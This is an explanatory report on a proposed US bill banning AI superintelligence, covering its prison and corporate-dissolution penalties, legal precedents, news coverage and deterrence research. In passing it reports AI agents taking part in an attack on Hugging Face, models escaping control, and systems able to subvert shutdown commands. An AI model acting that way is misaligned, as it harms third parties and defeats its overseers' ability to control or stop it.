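| Export control law (in force) | Exporting controlled goods or technology without a licence, among other violations | Willful | 20 years and $1 million |
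| Hawley's China decoupling bill, S. 321 | Importing AI technology from China or exporting it there | Willful | Same as export control law |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme | None reported | No prison term reported; fine of at least $1 million a day |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Failing to publish safety documents, report serious incidents or follow the company's own safety framework | Generally none | No prison; civil penalty of $1 million per violation |

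Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 321 in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that anyone could download. The bill would ban imports of Chinese AI technology. According to the text on LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site, it would apply the existing penalties in section 4819 to anyone who "willfully commits, willfully attempts to commit, or willfully conspires to commit" a violation. Critics pointed out that an American who downloaded DeepSeek's model might therefore face 20 years in prison.

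A 20-year maximum for an AI offence is therefore not new, and not only the left has proposed one. But Hawley's bill would be easier to comply with. It would ban trade with one country rather than ban a class of systems, and it would punish only willful violations. Its export ban would start 180 days after enactment, giving companies time to wind down their dealings.

Hawley's later bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also deals with superintelligence but does not ban it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Officials would assess how likely AI systems were to reach superintelligence or escape human control, and develop government options, including "potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. The energy secretary would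 have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress.

That bill sets a minimum penalty, whereas S. 5493 sets a maximum. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, describes a fine of "not less than $1,000,000 for each day of violation", with no stated maximum. A company that deployed an untested system for 90 days would owe at least $90 million. That is a serious sum for a startup, but the largest AI companies might treat it as a cost of doing business.

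California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is milder still. It lets companies build any system, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the computing threshold for the pause in S. 5493. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and a developer that makes a false statement about its safety risks has a defence if the statement was reasonable and the developer made it in good faith. Staff who trained a model able to automate AI research could go to prison under S. 5493, but their company would comply with SB 53 if it published the required documents, reported incidents and followed its own safety framework.

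## The penalty for companies: forced dissolution

Sanders and Casar named only one penalty for companies, writing in their summary of the bill that entities "shall be subject to the corporate death penalty". They did not explain the phrase. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, took it to mean that a company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business.

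A charter is the document a government uses to create a corporation. American judges have compared cancelling a charter to an execution since at least 1890, when New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of a sugar refiner that had joined an illegal trust (*People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.*). The court called the judgment "corporate death" and said it required "grave cause". The trust reorganized as a New Jersey company the next year and continued to refine sugar.

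It is unclear whether the bill text still includes forced dissolution or, if it does, how this would work. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story on the bill text, refers to "significant penalties" but gives only prison as an example. The relevant clause of S. 5493 has not been checked for this report.

### Who would decide

The reports do not specify who would start a dissolution case, who would decide it, or how strong the evidence would have to be. Existing federal law offers three models.

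| Route | Who would start the case | Who would decide | Standard of proof | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentence | Justice Department | A jury on guilt, a judge on the sentence | Beyond reasonable doubt | Fines that take all the assets of a company run mainly for crime |
| Civil lawsuit | Justice Department | A federal judge | More likely than not | Dissolution orders under the racketeering law |
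| Loss of a federal charter | Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department, with review by a court | Usually more likely than not | Termination of a bank's charter |

Sanders and Casar's summary lists dissolution and prison in the same sentence, as penalties for the same violations, which suggests that dissolution would be a criminal penalty. Under either of the other routes, a company could be dissolved on evidence too weak to convict any of its engineers.

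A company could be convicted even if its leaders did nothing wrong. A company is generally guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this principle in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after a railroad's managers paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. Appeals courts have since applied it even when the employee disobeyed company policy. If recklessness is enough under S. 5493, one team lead who ignored a bad test result could expose a company with thousands of staff to dissolution.

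A judge might have some discretion, because "shall be subject to" can mean that a company is liable to a penalty, not that it must receive it. However, the Act sets a penalty range for individuals but not for companies.

### Companies with state charters

Almost every American company gets its charter from a state. Anthropic, for example, incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general can ask the state's Court of Chancery to revoke a charter for "abuse" or "misuse" of corporate powers. New York's attorney general can sue to dissolve a company that persistently does business in a fraudulent or illegal way.

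State judges use this power sparingly. In 2020 New York sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, accusing its leaders of spending the group's money on themselves. In 2022 the judge rejected the request for dissolution but let the claims against the leaders go ahead. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed the association and its members, and that milder remedies could address it.

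Congress could not make the states bring such cases, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officers to carry out a federal programme. A state attorney general who did not want to lose a large local employer could decline.

But federal courts can act without the states. In *Northern Securities Co. v. United States* (1904), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a New Jersey charter put a railroad holding company beyond the reach of federal antitrust law. The racketeering law of 1970 goes further and allows federal judges to order the "dissolution or reorganization of any enterprise". A similar clause in S. 5493 would probably be enough. The company would be an empty shell even if the state's records still listed it.

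Sanders has already proposed overriding corporate charters in another bill. Fortune reported that in June he introduced legislation for a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. According to Reason (2026), the bill would override any limits in the companies' charters and force them to create and surrender stock to meet a 50% tax. Congress has not passed the bill, so it sets no legal precedent, but it shows that Sanders does not regard state charters as a barrier.

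### A federal charter for AI developers

The bill might avoid the problem by requiring AI companies to have a federal charter. It probably contains such a requirement, since Stan described charters and Reason mentioned "federally chartered AI companies." Neither article describes how the department could revoke a charter, though the power to grant charters would be of little use in enforcement without the power to revoke them.

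Congress can create such charters. The Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to charter a national bank in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). The effect of revoking a charter would depend on which of two meanings "charter" has in S. 5493.

"Charter" could mean the document that creates the company, as it does for a national bank. AI developers would then have to reorganize as federal corporations, and revocation would end the corporation. Or it could mean a licence that a state corporation holds in order to work on advanced AI. Losing such a licence would be a severe penalty, but a company like Google would still exist and could still sell advertising.

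Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a broader federal charter in 2018. Her Accountable Capitalism Act would have required every company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain one. A federal office could have revoked the charter for repeated and egregious lawbreaking if a state attorney general requested it. The bill never came to a vote.

Revoking charters would leave two large gaps. Companies would need charters only after the pause, so a company that broke the pause would have no charter to revoke. A company that built superintelligence in secret and never applied for a charter would not have one either. The government would need a court order or some other power to dissolve either company.

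A large company might also put its AI work into a subsidiary, so that dissolution would destroy only the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable merely because it owns and controls a subsidiary that broke the law. But the precursor ban covers funding, so a parent that knowingly paid for a banned model would probably violate it directly.

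### Assets, staff, shareholders and model weights

In an ordinary dissolution, a company stops doing business, sells what it owns, pays its creditors and gives anything left to its shareholders. Delaware keeps a dissolved company in existence for at least three years so that people can still sue it. If S. 5493 set no rules of its own, a court would probably appoint a receiver to carry out the dissolution.

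The receiver of an AI company could sell its chips, buildings and lawful models, but not a banned model, because the buyer would commit a crime by possessing it. The receiver would also need permission to hold the banned model's weights until they were destroyed. The new department would presumably supervise that destruction, as it would for superintelligence.

Shareholders could lose nearly everything even if the company owned valuable equipment. Suppose investors valued a developer at $200 billion, mostly because of models that turned out to be illegal. If the receiver sold everything else for $30 billion and the company owed $25 billion, shareholders would divide $5 billion, or 2.5% of what their shares had been worth. Pension funds and employees paid partly in stock would lose money along with the executives who caused the loss.

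Staff would lose their jobs but keep their skills, so a team that had trained a banned model could join a competitor or found a new company, much as the sugar trust moved to New Jersey. Congress could limit this by letting the department refuse a charter to a company run by the same people.

The government can have a model destroyed without dissolving its owner. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures, but did not make the company dissolve.

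### How the law treats convicted banks

The closest existing equivalent to the proposed penalty is in a banking law that Congress passed in 1992, after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International had pleaded guilty to laundering drug money. If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who charters national banks, must hold a hearing on whether to terminate the bank's charter. For a state-chartered bank, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation must hold a similar hearing on ending its deposit insurance. Few banks could survive without that insurance, so the federal government can in effect close a company that a state created.

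The law requires a hearing but does not dictate the result. Regulators must consider whether senior executives knew about the crime, whether the bank had policies to prevent it, how fully the bank cooperated, what controls it has added since and whether the local community would lose banking services. Applied to AI, this approach would keep one reckless employee from causing the dissolution of a company whose leaders had tried to obey the law. It would also require a jury to decide guilt and a regulator to decide whether to dissolve the company.

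No large bank has lost its charter this way. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money, among other crimes, and paid about $3 billion in penalties. Regulators capped the size of its American retail business but let it keep its charter. Warren complained that prosecutors had chosen a conspiracy charge that spared the bank a hearing.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. Andersen employees shredded documents about Enron as regulators began to investigate it. Prosecutors charged the firm itself in March 2002, and in June a jury convicted it of obstructing justice.

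Andersen's sentence was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, which the firm could easily have survived. But the Securities and Exchange Commission does not let convicted felons audit public companies, and Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. Its US workforce fell from about 28,000 people to about 200 by 2005.

In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if the firm "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful". The Court held that prosecutors had to prove the firm knew it was doing wrong. Prosecutors did not retry the case, and by then too little of the firm remained to rebuild.

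A prosecution under S. 5493 could go wrong in a similar way. The judge in the first trial would have to explain a new recklessness standard and the phrase "could lead to" with no earlier cases as a guide, so an appeals court might well find a mistake. Congress could reduce the risk by postponing dissolution until all appeals had ended, while a court-appointed monitor kept the banned model switched off.

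A delay might not have saved Andersen, though. Clients had begun to leave before the indictment because of the Enron scandal, and many more left before the verdict. Most companies are less fragile than an auditor, whose business depends almost entirely on its reputation. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff found in a 2013 article that no publicly traded company had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010, but those companies were not facing a statute that ordered their dissolution.

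### Dissolution or fines

Supporters of dissolution can argue that fines mean little to large AI companies. If S. 5493 set no fine, general federal law would allow up to $500,000 for each felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum fine is $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024:

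$350 billion ÷ 366 days ≈ $960 million a day

The minimum fine would therefore have been about 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's revenue. Even the Federal Trade Commission's record $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019, for violating users' privacy, equalled about a month of the company's revenue, and Facebook's share price rose on the news.

Congress could set larger fines. European data protection law, for example, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. But a company that expected superintelligence to make it the richest in history might pay even that, and would still have the staff and chips to try again. A fine is also a poor punishment for risking harm that no amount of money could repair. This argument against fines is strongest for superintelligence and much weaker for a small model that can deceive people.

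Dissolution would also harm people who had done nothing wrong. A hospital that used one of the company's lawful models to summarize patient records could lose access to it with little notice, and the company's cleaners and accountants would lose their jobs along with the people who trained the banned system. The racketeering law partly addresses this by requiring judges to make "due provision for the rights of innocent persons". A judge could let a receiver run the lawful services until a buyer took them over. But the most likely buyers would be other AI companies, so dissolving one leading developer could make the others more powerful.

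Prosecutors may also hesitate to seek such a drastic penalty. In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that weak controls had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it. The Justice Department agreed to postpone and eventually drop the charges if HSBC paid $1.9 billion and reformed. A congressional staff report later found that senior officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, partly because the officials feared a financial crisis. An AI company that supplied the armed forces and thousands of businesses might receive the same treatment. If Sanders's stock tax also became law, the government would have to dissolve a company in which it owned a large share.

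TD Bank's case suggests that making dissolution automatic would only move the decision to an earlier stage, when prosecutors choose the charge. Adding lesser penalties would help more. If a court could order the company to delete the banned model, bar it from large training runs for several years and fine it a share of its revenue, prosecutors would not have to choose between destroying a company and leaving it alone. They could reserve dissolution for companies that deliberately built superintelligence or kept breaking the law after a first conviction.

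## How news outlets described the penalties

Of the eleven articles compared below, five mentioned prison in the headline and one mentioned the corporate death penalty.

Coverage came in three bursts. The first was on 3 September, when reporters had only the one-page summary and a press release. Several technology sites took up the story on 13 and 14 September, before the sponsors had released a bill. The last burst began when the bill text came out on 23 September.

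Three of the articles come from conservative outlets. *Socialists Sanders and Casar Want 20 Years in Prison for AI Innovators* (Charles, 2026) in Townhall and *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* (Stoll) in the Daily Wire covered the announcement, while the Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) is an opinion piece. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* and TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) come from sites that mostly cover computer equipment. *Bernie Sanders Proposes Banning Superintelligent AI and Imprisoning Developers for 20 Years* (Tangermann, 2026) appeared in Futurism, a science and technology site.

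| Outlet and date | Who would go to prison | For what | Nuclear comparison | Status of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 3 September | No mention of prison | No mention of penalties | None | Announced; full text "not yet been released" |
| Gizmodo, 3 September | "the individuals in charge" | Trying to build superintelligence | Repeated, not tested | Wrongly "introduced today" |
| Charles (Townhall), 3 September | "AI Innovators" | Developing superintelligence | Unchecked | Proposed |
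| Stoll (Daily Wire), before 23 September | Individuals who violated the restrictions | Violating the ban or the pause | Quoted and attributed, not tested | "Plans to introduce" |
| The Patriot Post, 9 September | "individual violators" | Developing superintelligence | None | Announced |
| Tom's Hardware, 13 September | "AI devs", "entities/developers" | Violating the ban or the pause | Repeated as fact | Announced |
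| TechSpot, 14 September | "developers", "violators" | Ignoring the bill's restrictions | Repeated as fact | Announced |
| Tangermann (Futurism), 14 September | "Developers" | Developing superintelligence | Unchecked | Announced |
| Cappelletti (Associated Press), 23 September | Nobody specified | "Violations", "in some cases" | None for the penalties | Sponsors supplied the bill |
| Stan (The Next Web), 25 September | "violators" | Violating the ban or the pause | Unchecked | Introduced; links to the text |
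| Reason, 19 November | Any "person", including company policymakers | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system, even recklessly | Unchecked | Introduced; links to the text |

"Unchecked" means that nobody has verified the point for this comparison.

### Who would go to prison

Sanders and Casar wrote in the summary that "persons" could go to prison, which could mean anyone from a chief executive to a student. Most of the early headlines used narrower terms. TechSpot and Tangermann wrote "developers", and Tom's Hardware wrote "AI devs". In AI policy, "developer" often means a company such as OpenAI, but a company can't go to prison, so most readers would probably take the word to mean programmers. An executive who ordered a banned training run without writing any code would also be at risk of prison.

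Gizmodo made the opposite mistake by limiting prison to "the individuals in charge", a limit that does not appear in the summary. A junior engineer who relied on Gizmodo might conclude that they were exempt from prison, as might an executive who relied on the "AI devs" headline.

The phrase "AI Innovators" in Charles's headline is too broad. Someone who designed a better AI system for scheduling hospital shifts would be an innovator but would normally have no reason to worry about the ban or the pause. The article's one-line description, "dangerous artificial superintelligence development", is narrower.

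The safest term for those facing penalties was "violators", which Stan and The Patriot Post both used. It is vague, since it fits anyone who breaks a law, but it was still accurate after the bill text came out. "Developers" turned out to be too narrow because, according to Reason, the text also covers people who possess or fund a banned system. An investor or a hobbyist with a downloaded model could therefore face charges without having developed anything.

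### What the prison term would punish

The summary applies the maximum 20-year prison sentence to violations of both the pause and the ban. Gizmodo did not mention the pause, and The Patriot Post mentioned it but tied the penalties only to "superintelligent" AI development. Leaving out the penalties for violating the pause matters because companies already train models of the size it would cover, whereas nobody has yet built superintelligence.

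Stoll and Tom's Hardware got this right. Tom's Hardware referred to violations of "the pauses and prohibitions", although its headline mentioned only superintelligence.

The reports also differed on attempted violations, which are punishable for both individuals and companies according to the summary. Gizmodo reflected this by describing a company "caught trying to build superintelligence". Stoll reported that companies would face dissolution for attempting to violate or circumvent the restrictions, but mentioned only individuals who "violated" them. A reader could reasonably infer that a failed attempt would lead to penalties for the company but not its staff.

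Some of the disagreement arose because the sponsors' press release included systems able to subvert shutdown commands in the ban and their summary did not. Gizmodo and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, followed the press release and reported that such systems would be illegal. Stoll used the summary and did not report this.

### Headlines without "up to"

Four headlines make the 20-year maximum look like a fixed term. Charles wrote that the sponsors "Want 20 Years in Prison", Tom's Hardware wrote of a "20 year prison sentence", and TechSpot wrote that the bill would threaten developers with 20 years. Tangermann's "Imprisoning Developers for 20 Years" most strongly suggests a fixed term.

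Tom's Hardware and TechSpot left "up to" out of their headlines but included it in their articles, and TechSpot also quoted the summary's "not more than 20 years". The omission matters because existing sentencing guidelines suggest that a developer who only wanted to beat a competitor would get between one and eight years, far less than the maximum.

Prison did not appear in the 23 September headlines from the Associated Press, Fortune or Scripps News. The Associated Press led with the ban and the new department, and Fortune ran the same story under a headline that used Sanders's remark about slowing down. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), a Scripps News report, paired the bill with technology executives' appeals to the United Nations.

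Stan's article has two headlines. The one at the top of the page is about the ban and the Department of AI, while the one for search engines and social media ends with "jail violators". The description shown with shared links correctly gives the maximum sentence as "up to 20 years in prison" but does not mention the new department.

### The nuclear comparison

Sanders and Casar called the prison term "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Developing a nuclear weapon carries a prison sentence of at least 25 years, so the claim is defensible only because of the words "related to".

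Technology sites dropped those two words. TechSpot wrote below its headline that the term was similar to penalties "for" unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and Gizmodo called the penalties "on par with" those for developing them illegally. Tom's Hardware went further, writing that the penalty "matches that facing rogue nuclear weapon designers". Each change turned a claim that the sponsors could have defended into a false one.

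Stoll handled the comparison better, quoting the full sentence and attributing it to Sanders's office, so readers could see that the sponsors had made the claim and that the Daily Wire had not confirmed it. But Stoll did not check the claim either. None of the four outlets cited a nuclear law alongside the comparison, although the Atomic Energy Act is public and its penalty section is short.

The Associated Press story did not repeat the comparison. Cappelletti mentioned nuclear weapons only in connection with arms control, which Sanders had cited as a model for an agreement with China. A reporter working from the bill text probably would not have found the comparison, because statutes set penalties without comparing them to others. It came from the sponsors' publicity and spread most widely when reporters had nothing else to work from.

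### Errors and their causes

The most common mistake in news reports was to say on 3 September that the sponsors had introduced the bill. Introduction in Congress is a formal step in which a senator submits the text, a clerk gives it a number, and the government publishes the wording. This happened on 23 September.

Gizmodo, the Washington Examiner and MeriTalk all made this mistake. So did *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of AI incidents. Its title correctly uses "Propose", but its text uses "introduced".

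Some of these reports may have used "introduce" in its everyday sense of presenting something new. Some reporters may also have seen an earlier headline on the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The headline is now "Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation", and the text refers to "forthcoming legislation". But the page's web address lacks the "to" before "introduce", although it keeps the "to" before "ban", and publishing systems usually build the address from the first version of a headline. The office may therefore have first announced that the two lawmakers "introduce" the bill and corrected the headline later.

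Other outlets avoided the problem. Axios reported that the full text was not yet out, and Stoll wrote that Sanders "plans to introduce" the bill. Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026) reposted a report in which The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, wrote that the sponsors "are calling for" a ban.

Some outlets that correctly wrote "announced" still treated the summary as if it were the bill, whose text was not yet public. Tom's Hardware discussed the bill's "specific wording" but quoted the summary. TechSpot referred to "the penalties section", which was a single bullet point. Readers could easily have assumed that the reporters had read the bill and found nothing in it about what an offender had to know or intend.

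Several smaller errors concern the bill's contents or its sponsors.

| What the outlet reported | Outlet | What the sponsors' documents show |
|---|---|---|
| "Entities" could go to prison | Tom's Hardware | Companies would face dissolution; only people would face prison |
| The pause would cover "all AI development" | The Patriot Post | It would cover advanced AI |
| The pause would last until Congress set safety rules | MeriTalk | A new federal agency would set them |
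| An "oversight committee" would enforce the ban | Gizmodo | A cabinet-level agency would enforce it |
| Casar is a senator called "Cezar" | Tom's Hardware | Greg Casar is a member of the House |
| Sanders is a Democrat | Tangermann | Sanders is an independent |

Tom's Hardware seems to have merged the two halves of the summary's penalty sentence, one about entities and the other about persons. The Patriot Post described the pause as a halt to all AI, just after correctly quoting it as applying to "advanced AI development". It also wrote that the agency could destroy "non-compliant tech systems", but the quoted phrase does not appear in the summary, which mentions only the destruction of superintelligence.

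Second-hand reporting may have played a part. The Patriot Post's account of the bill linked to other news outlets rather than to the sponsors' documents. Its link on the word "bill" leads to a Daily Wire article that, judging by its URL, is about Sanders's demand that companies pause AI development, not this bill.

Tangermann's link to a post by Sanders contains a tag with the address of TechSpot's article, published earlier the same day, so Tangermann apparently copied the link from there. The two articles may still have had separate sources for the penalties, but the shared link is a reason not to count them as two independent confirmations.

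### What changed after 23 September

The Associated Press had the bill before any other outlet, and its reporter, Cappelletti, wrote one sentence about the penalties. That sentence was the first in the coverage to qualify the 20-year maximum, with the words "in some cases", but Cappelletti did not say which cases, who could be charged or what a defendant would have to know.

Fortune and ABC News republished the same story, so although the phrase appears on many sites, its only source is one reporter's reading of the bill.

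In the Associated Press story, Cappelletti also left out the corporate death penalty, which had been prominent in the early coverage, and did not say whether the sponsors had dropped it. Stoll had earlier pointed out that Sanders's office did not explain how the penalty would work or whether a company would have to sell its assets.

Stan linked to the bill text and the sponsors' section-by-section explanation. It also reported the computing threshold for the pause, which was not in the summary. Roll Call reported several of the precursor characteristics on the day the text came out.

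Early articles gave the impression that the law was aimed at people who set out to build superintelligence. On 19 November, eight weeks after the text became public, Reason pointed out that the criminal penalties also cover recklessness.

News outlets rarely update a story when the document it is based on changes. The Washington Examiner lists 12:10 p.m. on 3 September as both the publication and last-update time of its article, which still describes the bill as introduced that day. Gizmodo's article also still reads "Introduced today".

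### Tone and omissions

Technology sites emphasized how severe the penalties were. TechSpot called them one of the bill's "more worrying sections" for anyone who ignored the restrictions, and Tom's Hardware called them "pretty severe". Neither site seemed clearly for or against the bill. Tom's Hardware expected strong opposition in Congress but thought industry leaders' own warnings might unite politicians.

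The conservative articles differ more from each other than from the rest. The Patriot Post attacked the bill as an economic and geopolitical disaster and speculated, without giving evidence, that China might be paying for Sanders's campaign. Stoll's article used neutral language and gave one of the most accurate early accounts of the penalties. For the other side of the debate, it quoted Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had just warned officials from the G20 countries against failing to take advantage of AI.

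Common Dreams largely followed the sponsors in presenting the bill as a response to security failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. TechSpot gave the most detail on these incidents and reported that around 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios and Gizmodo also described the attack.

Stoll, The Patriot Post and Cappelletti did not describe any of these break-ins. Without that information, a 20-year maximum looks like a response to a purely hypothetical danger. Neither this omission nor mentions of China followed political lines. The Associated Press also left out the break-ins, and both its story and The Patriot Post mentioned China, while Stoll's article did not.

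Reason, the only libertarian outlet in the comparison, was openly sceptical, remarking that saving humanity "naturally" required a new cabinet department. It also examined the bill's wording more closely than the other outlets did. However, its headline described the bill as criminalizing "Today's AI", whereas a criminal law punishes people and companies for what they do with a system. Whether an engineer at a leading laboratory would go to prison depends on what that engineer knew, which the article discusses under recklessness but the headline omits.

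## Whether the threat of prison would work

If someone built a superintelligence that escaped human control, a prison sentence might come too late to matter. The 20-year maximum would have to work mainly by deterring people from building one. Research on other crimes suggests that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does.

### The case for prison

Sanders and Casar have said much more about why AI is dangerous than about why violators should go to prison. In the September press release, Sanders's office defended the prison term only by comparing it with nuclear weapons law. Any other argument for prison has to rest on the danger of AI. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar complained that Congress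 and the president had "essentially done nothing" while companies kept admitting that their models had escaped control.

The AI company employees who endorsed the bill also emphasized the danger. Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer, said the most likely outcome of the current path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Neither mentioned prison in the remarks Cappelletti quoted, so they support the ban but not necessarily the penalty.

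Danger on this scale does support a standard economic argument for prison. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in a 1985 article that fines deter too little when the possible harm exceeds everything the offender owns. Suppose a company worth $200 billion could earn $50 billion from a project with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, which is roughly the world's annual output:

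expected damage = 1% × $100 trillion = $1 trillion

company's expected loss = 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion

Even if the company had to pay for the damage with everything it owned, its owners would still think the project was worth the risk. A fine for starting the project, whether or not anything went wrong, would be a better deterrent, but it would have to be very large, or regulators would have to catch most violators.

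Employees would also face prison personally, unlike a fine on their company. A company can offer an engineer a bonus for taking a legal risk, but it cannot serve the prison sentence for them. An engineer told to start a banned training run could refuse and point to the law, and any replacement would face the same threat.

Congress made a similar threat in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal. The law required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying a false one. The threat led many executives to make their subordinates sign similar statements. Convictions were harder to get. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the law, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud and testified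 for the prosecution.

### Getting caught or serving longer

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found much more consistent evidence that the risk of being caught deters people than that longer sentences do.

David Lee and Justin McCrary (2017) tested whether longer sentences deter crime by following young offenders in Florida as they turned 18, the age at which courts begin to punish them much more harshly. If harsher punishment were a strong deterrent, offending should have dropped sharply at that birthday. They estimated a drop of only 2%, and their data ruled out a drop of 11% or more.

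The threat of a very long sentence can deter some crime. California's "three strikes" law of 1994 threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for another felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) compared people with two such convictions to people who had also stood trial for two serious offences but were convicted of a lesser crime the second time. The first group had 17–20% fewer later felony arrests, a modest reduction for such a severe threat.

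A greater risk of being caught can have a much larger effect. After a bomb destroyed a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police officers outside Jewish and Muslim institutions around the clock. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2004) found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, although the penalty for stealing a car had not changed. Thefts one or two blocks away hardly fell.

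Making punishment certain does not always deter crime, however. In a trial in Hawaii, people on probation who faced a few days in jail for every violation were 55% less likely to be arrested for a new crime than others on probation. A larger trial at four mainland sites found no such benefit.

The difference between certainty and severity matters because two policies can look equally harsh on paper:

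10% chance of conviction × 20 years = 2 years

50% chance of conviction × 4 years = 2 years

Based on Nagin's evidence, the second policy would probably deter more people. It would also do much less harm to the people convicted, which matters if juries sometimes make mistakes.

### Evidence on companies

Studies of car thieves and teenagers are weak evidence about AI executives, but research on companies points in a similar direction. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces randomly chosen for safety inspections with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% with no detectable loss of jobs, even though inspectors mostly impose modest fines.

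Encouraging people to confess can also help. In 1993 the Justice Department made its leniency programme for price-fixing more generous and more predictable. Nathan Miller (2009) estimated from two decades of federal cases that the change made cartels 59% less likely to form and 62% more likely to be discovered. These figures depend on a mathematical model, because nobody can count undiscovered cartels.

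Sally Simpson and colleagues (2014) reviewed dozens of studies of corporate crime. They found that governments got the most consistent results by combining several measures, such as regular inspections, advice to companies and penalties. They found only weak evidence that tougher laws or punishments worked on their own.

### A few large AI companies

In some ways, AI companies should be easier to deter than ordinary offenders. They plan large training runs months ahead, usually with lawyers available, and need data centres that are hard to hide. Their staff also have a lot to lose from any criminal charge. Steven Klepper and Nagin (1989) asked graduate students about hypothetical chances to cheat on their taxes. When the worst outcome was a private bill from the tax office, the students mostly weighed the costs against the gains, but a risk of criminal prosecution deterred many of them altogether.

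This supports making violations a crime, but not necessarily a 20-year maximum. A research lead who would lose their career and reputation after any conviction may be almost as afraid of three years in prison as of 20. The longer maximum might matter more to a founder who expects superintelligence to bring enormous wealth.

Large companies can also break the law without being caught. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected by studying companies that had to find new auditors after Arthur Andersen collapsed. These companies came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The researchers concluded that in normal times only about a third of frauds at large public companies come to light, even though auditors, investors and a regulator are watching those companies.

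Violations of the pause would probably be easier to spot than accounting fraud, because a run of 10^25 operations needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Violations of the precursor ban could be harder to spot, since a small team could use a few machines to train a model to deceive people. OpenAI reportedly took nearly two weeks to notice what its own agents were doing, and an outside regulator might take longer.

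AI developers' motives could also weaken deterrence. Some believe that superintelligence is coming anyway and that the world will be safer if they build it first. Someone who thinks the alternative is a Chinese superintelligence, or human extinction, may accept a serious risk of prison.

Superintelligence also sets a higher standard for success than most crimes do. A law that halves car theft is a triumph, but supporters of the ban fear that a single violation could be fatal. Suppose ten companies each had a 5% chance of breaking the ban in any year, and the threat of prison cut that to 2.5%:

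| | At least one violation in a year | At least one violation in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the threat | 40% | 99% |
| With the threat | 22% | 92% |

The percentages are invented, and the example is simplified by treating the companies' decisions as independent. But it shows why a threat that criminologists would consider effective could still fail to prevent superintelligence. Officials would also need to be able to stop a training run before it finished.

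### Moving abroad

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". His post, published on the day of the announcement, did not discuss the prison term. But the threat of prison would add to the problem of the US falling behind, because an engineer who could face 20 years has a stronger reason to leave the country than one whose employer might pay a fine.

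Scientists sometimes move abroad for much smaller reasons than the threat of prison. In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell researcher in San Francisco, left for Cambridge in England while the US government was debating whether to restrict federal funding for the field. AI researchers could move just as easily, and they would take their knowledge with them.

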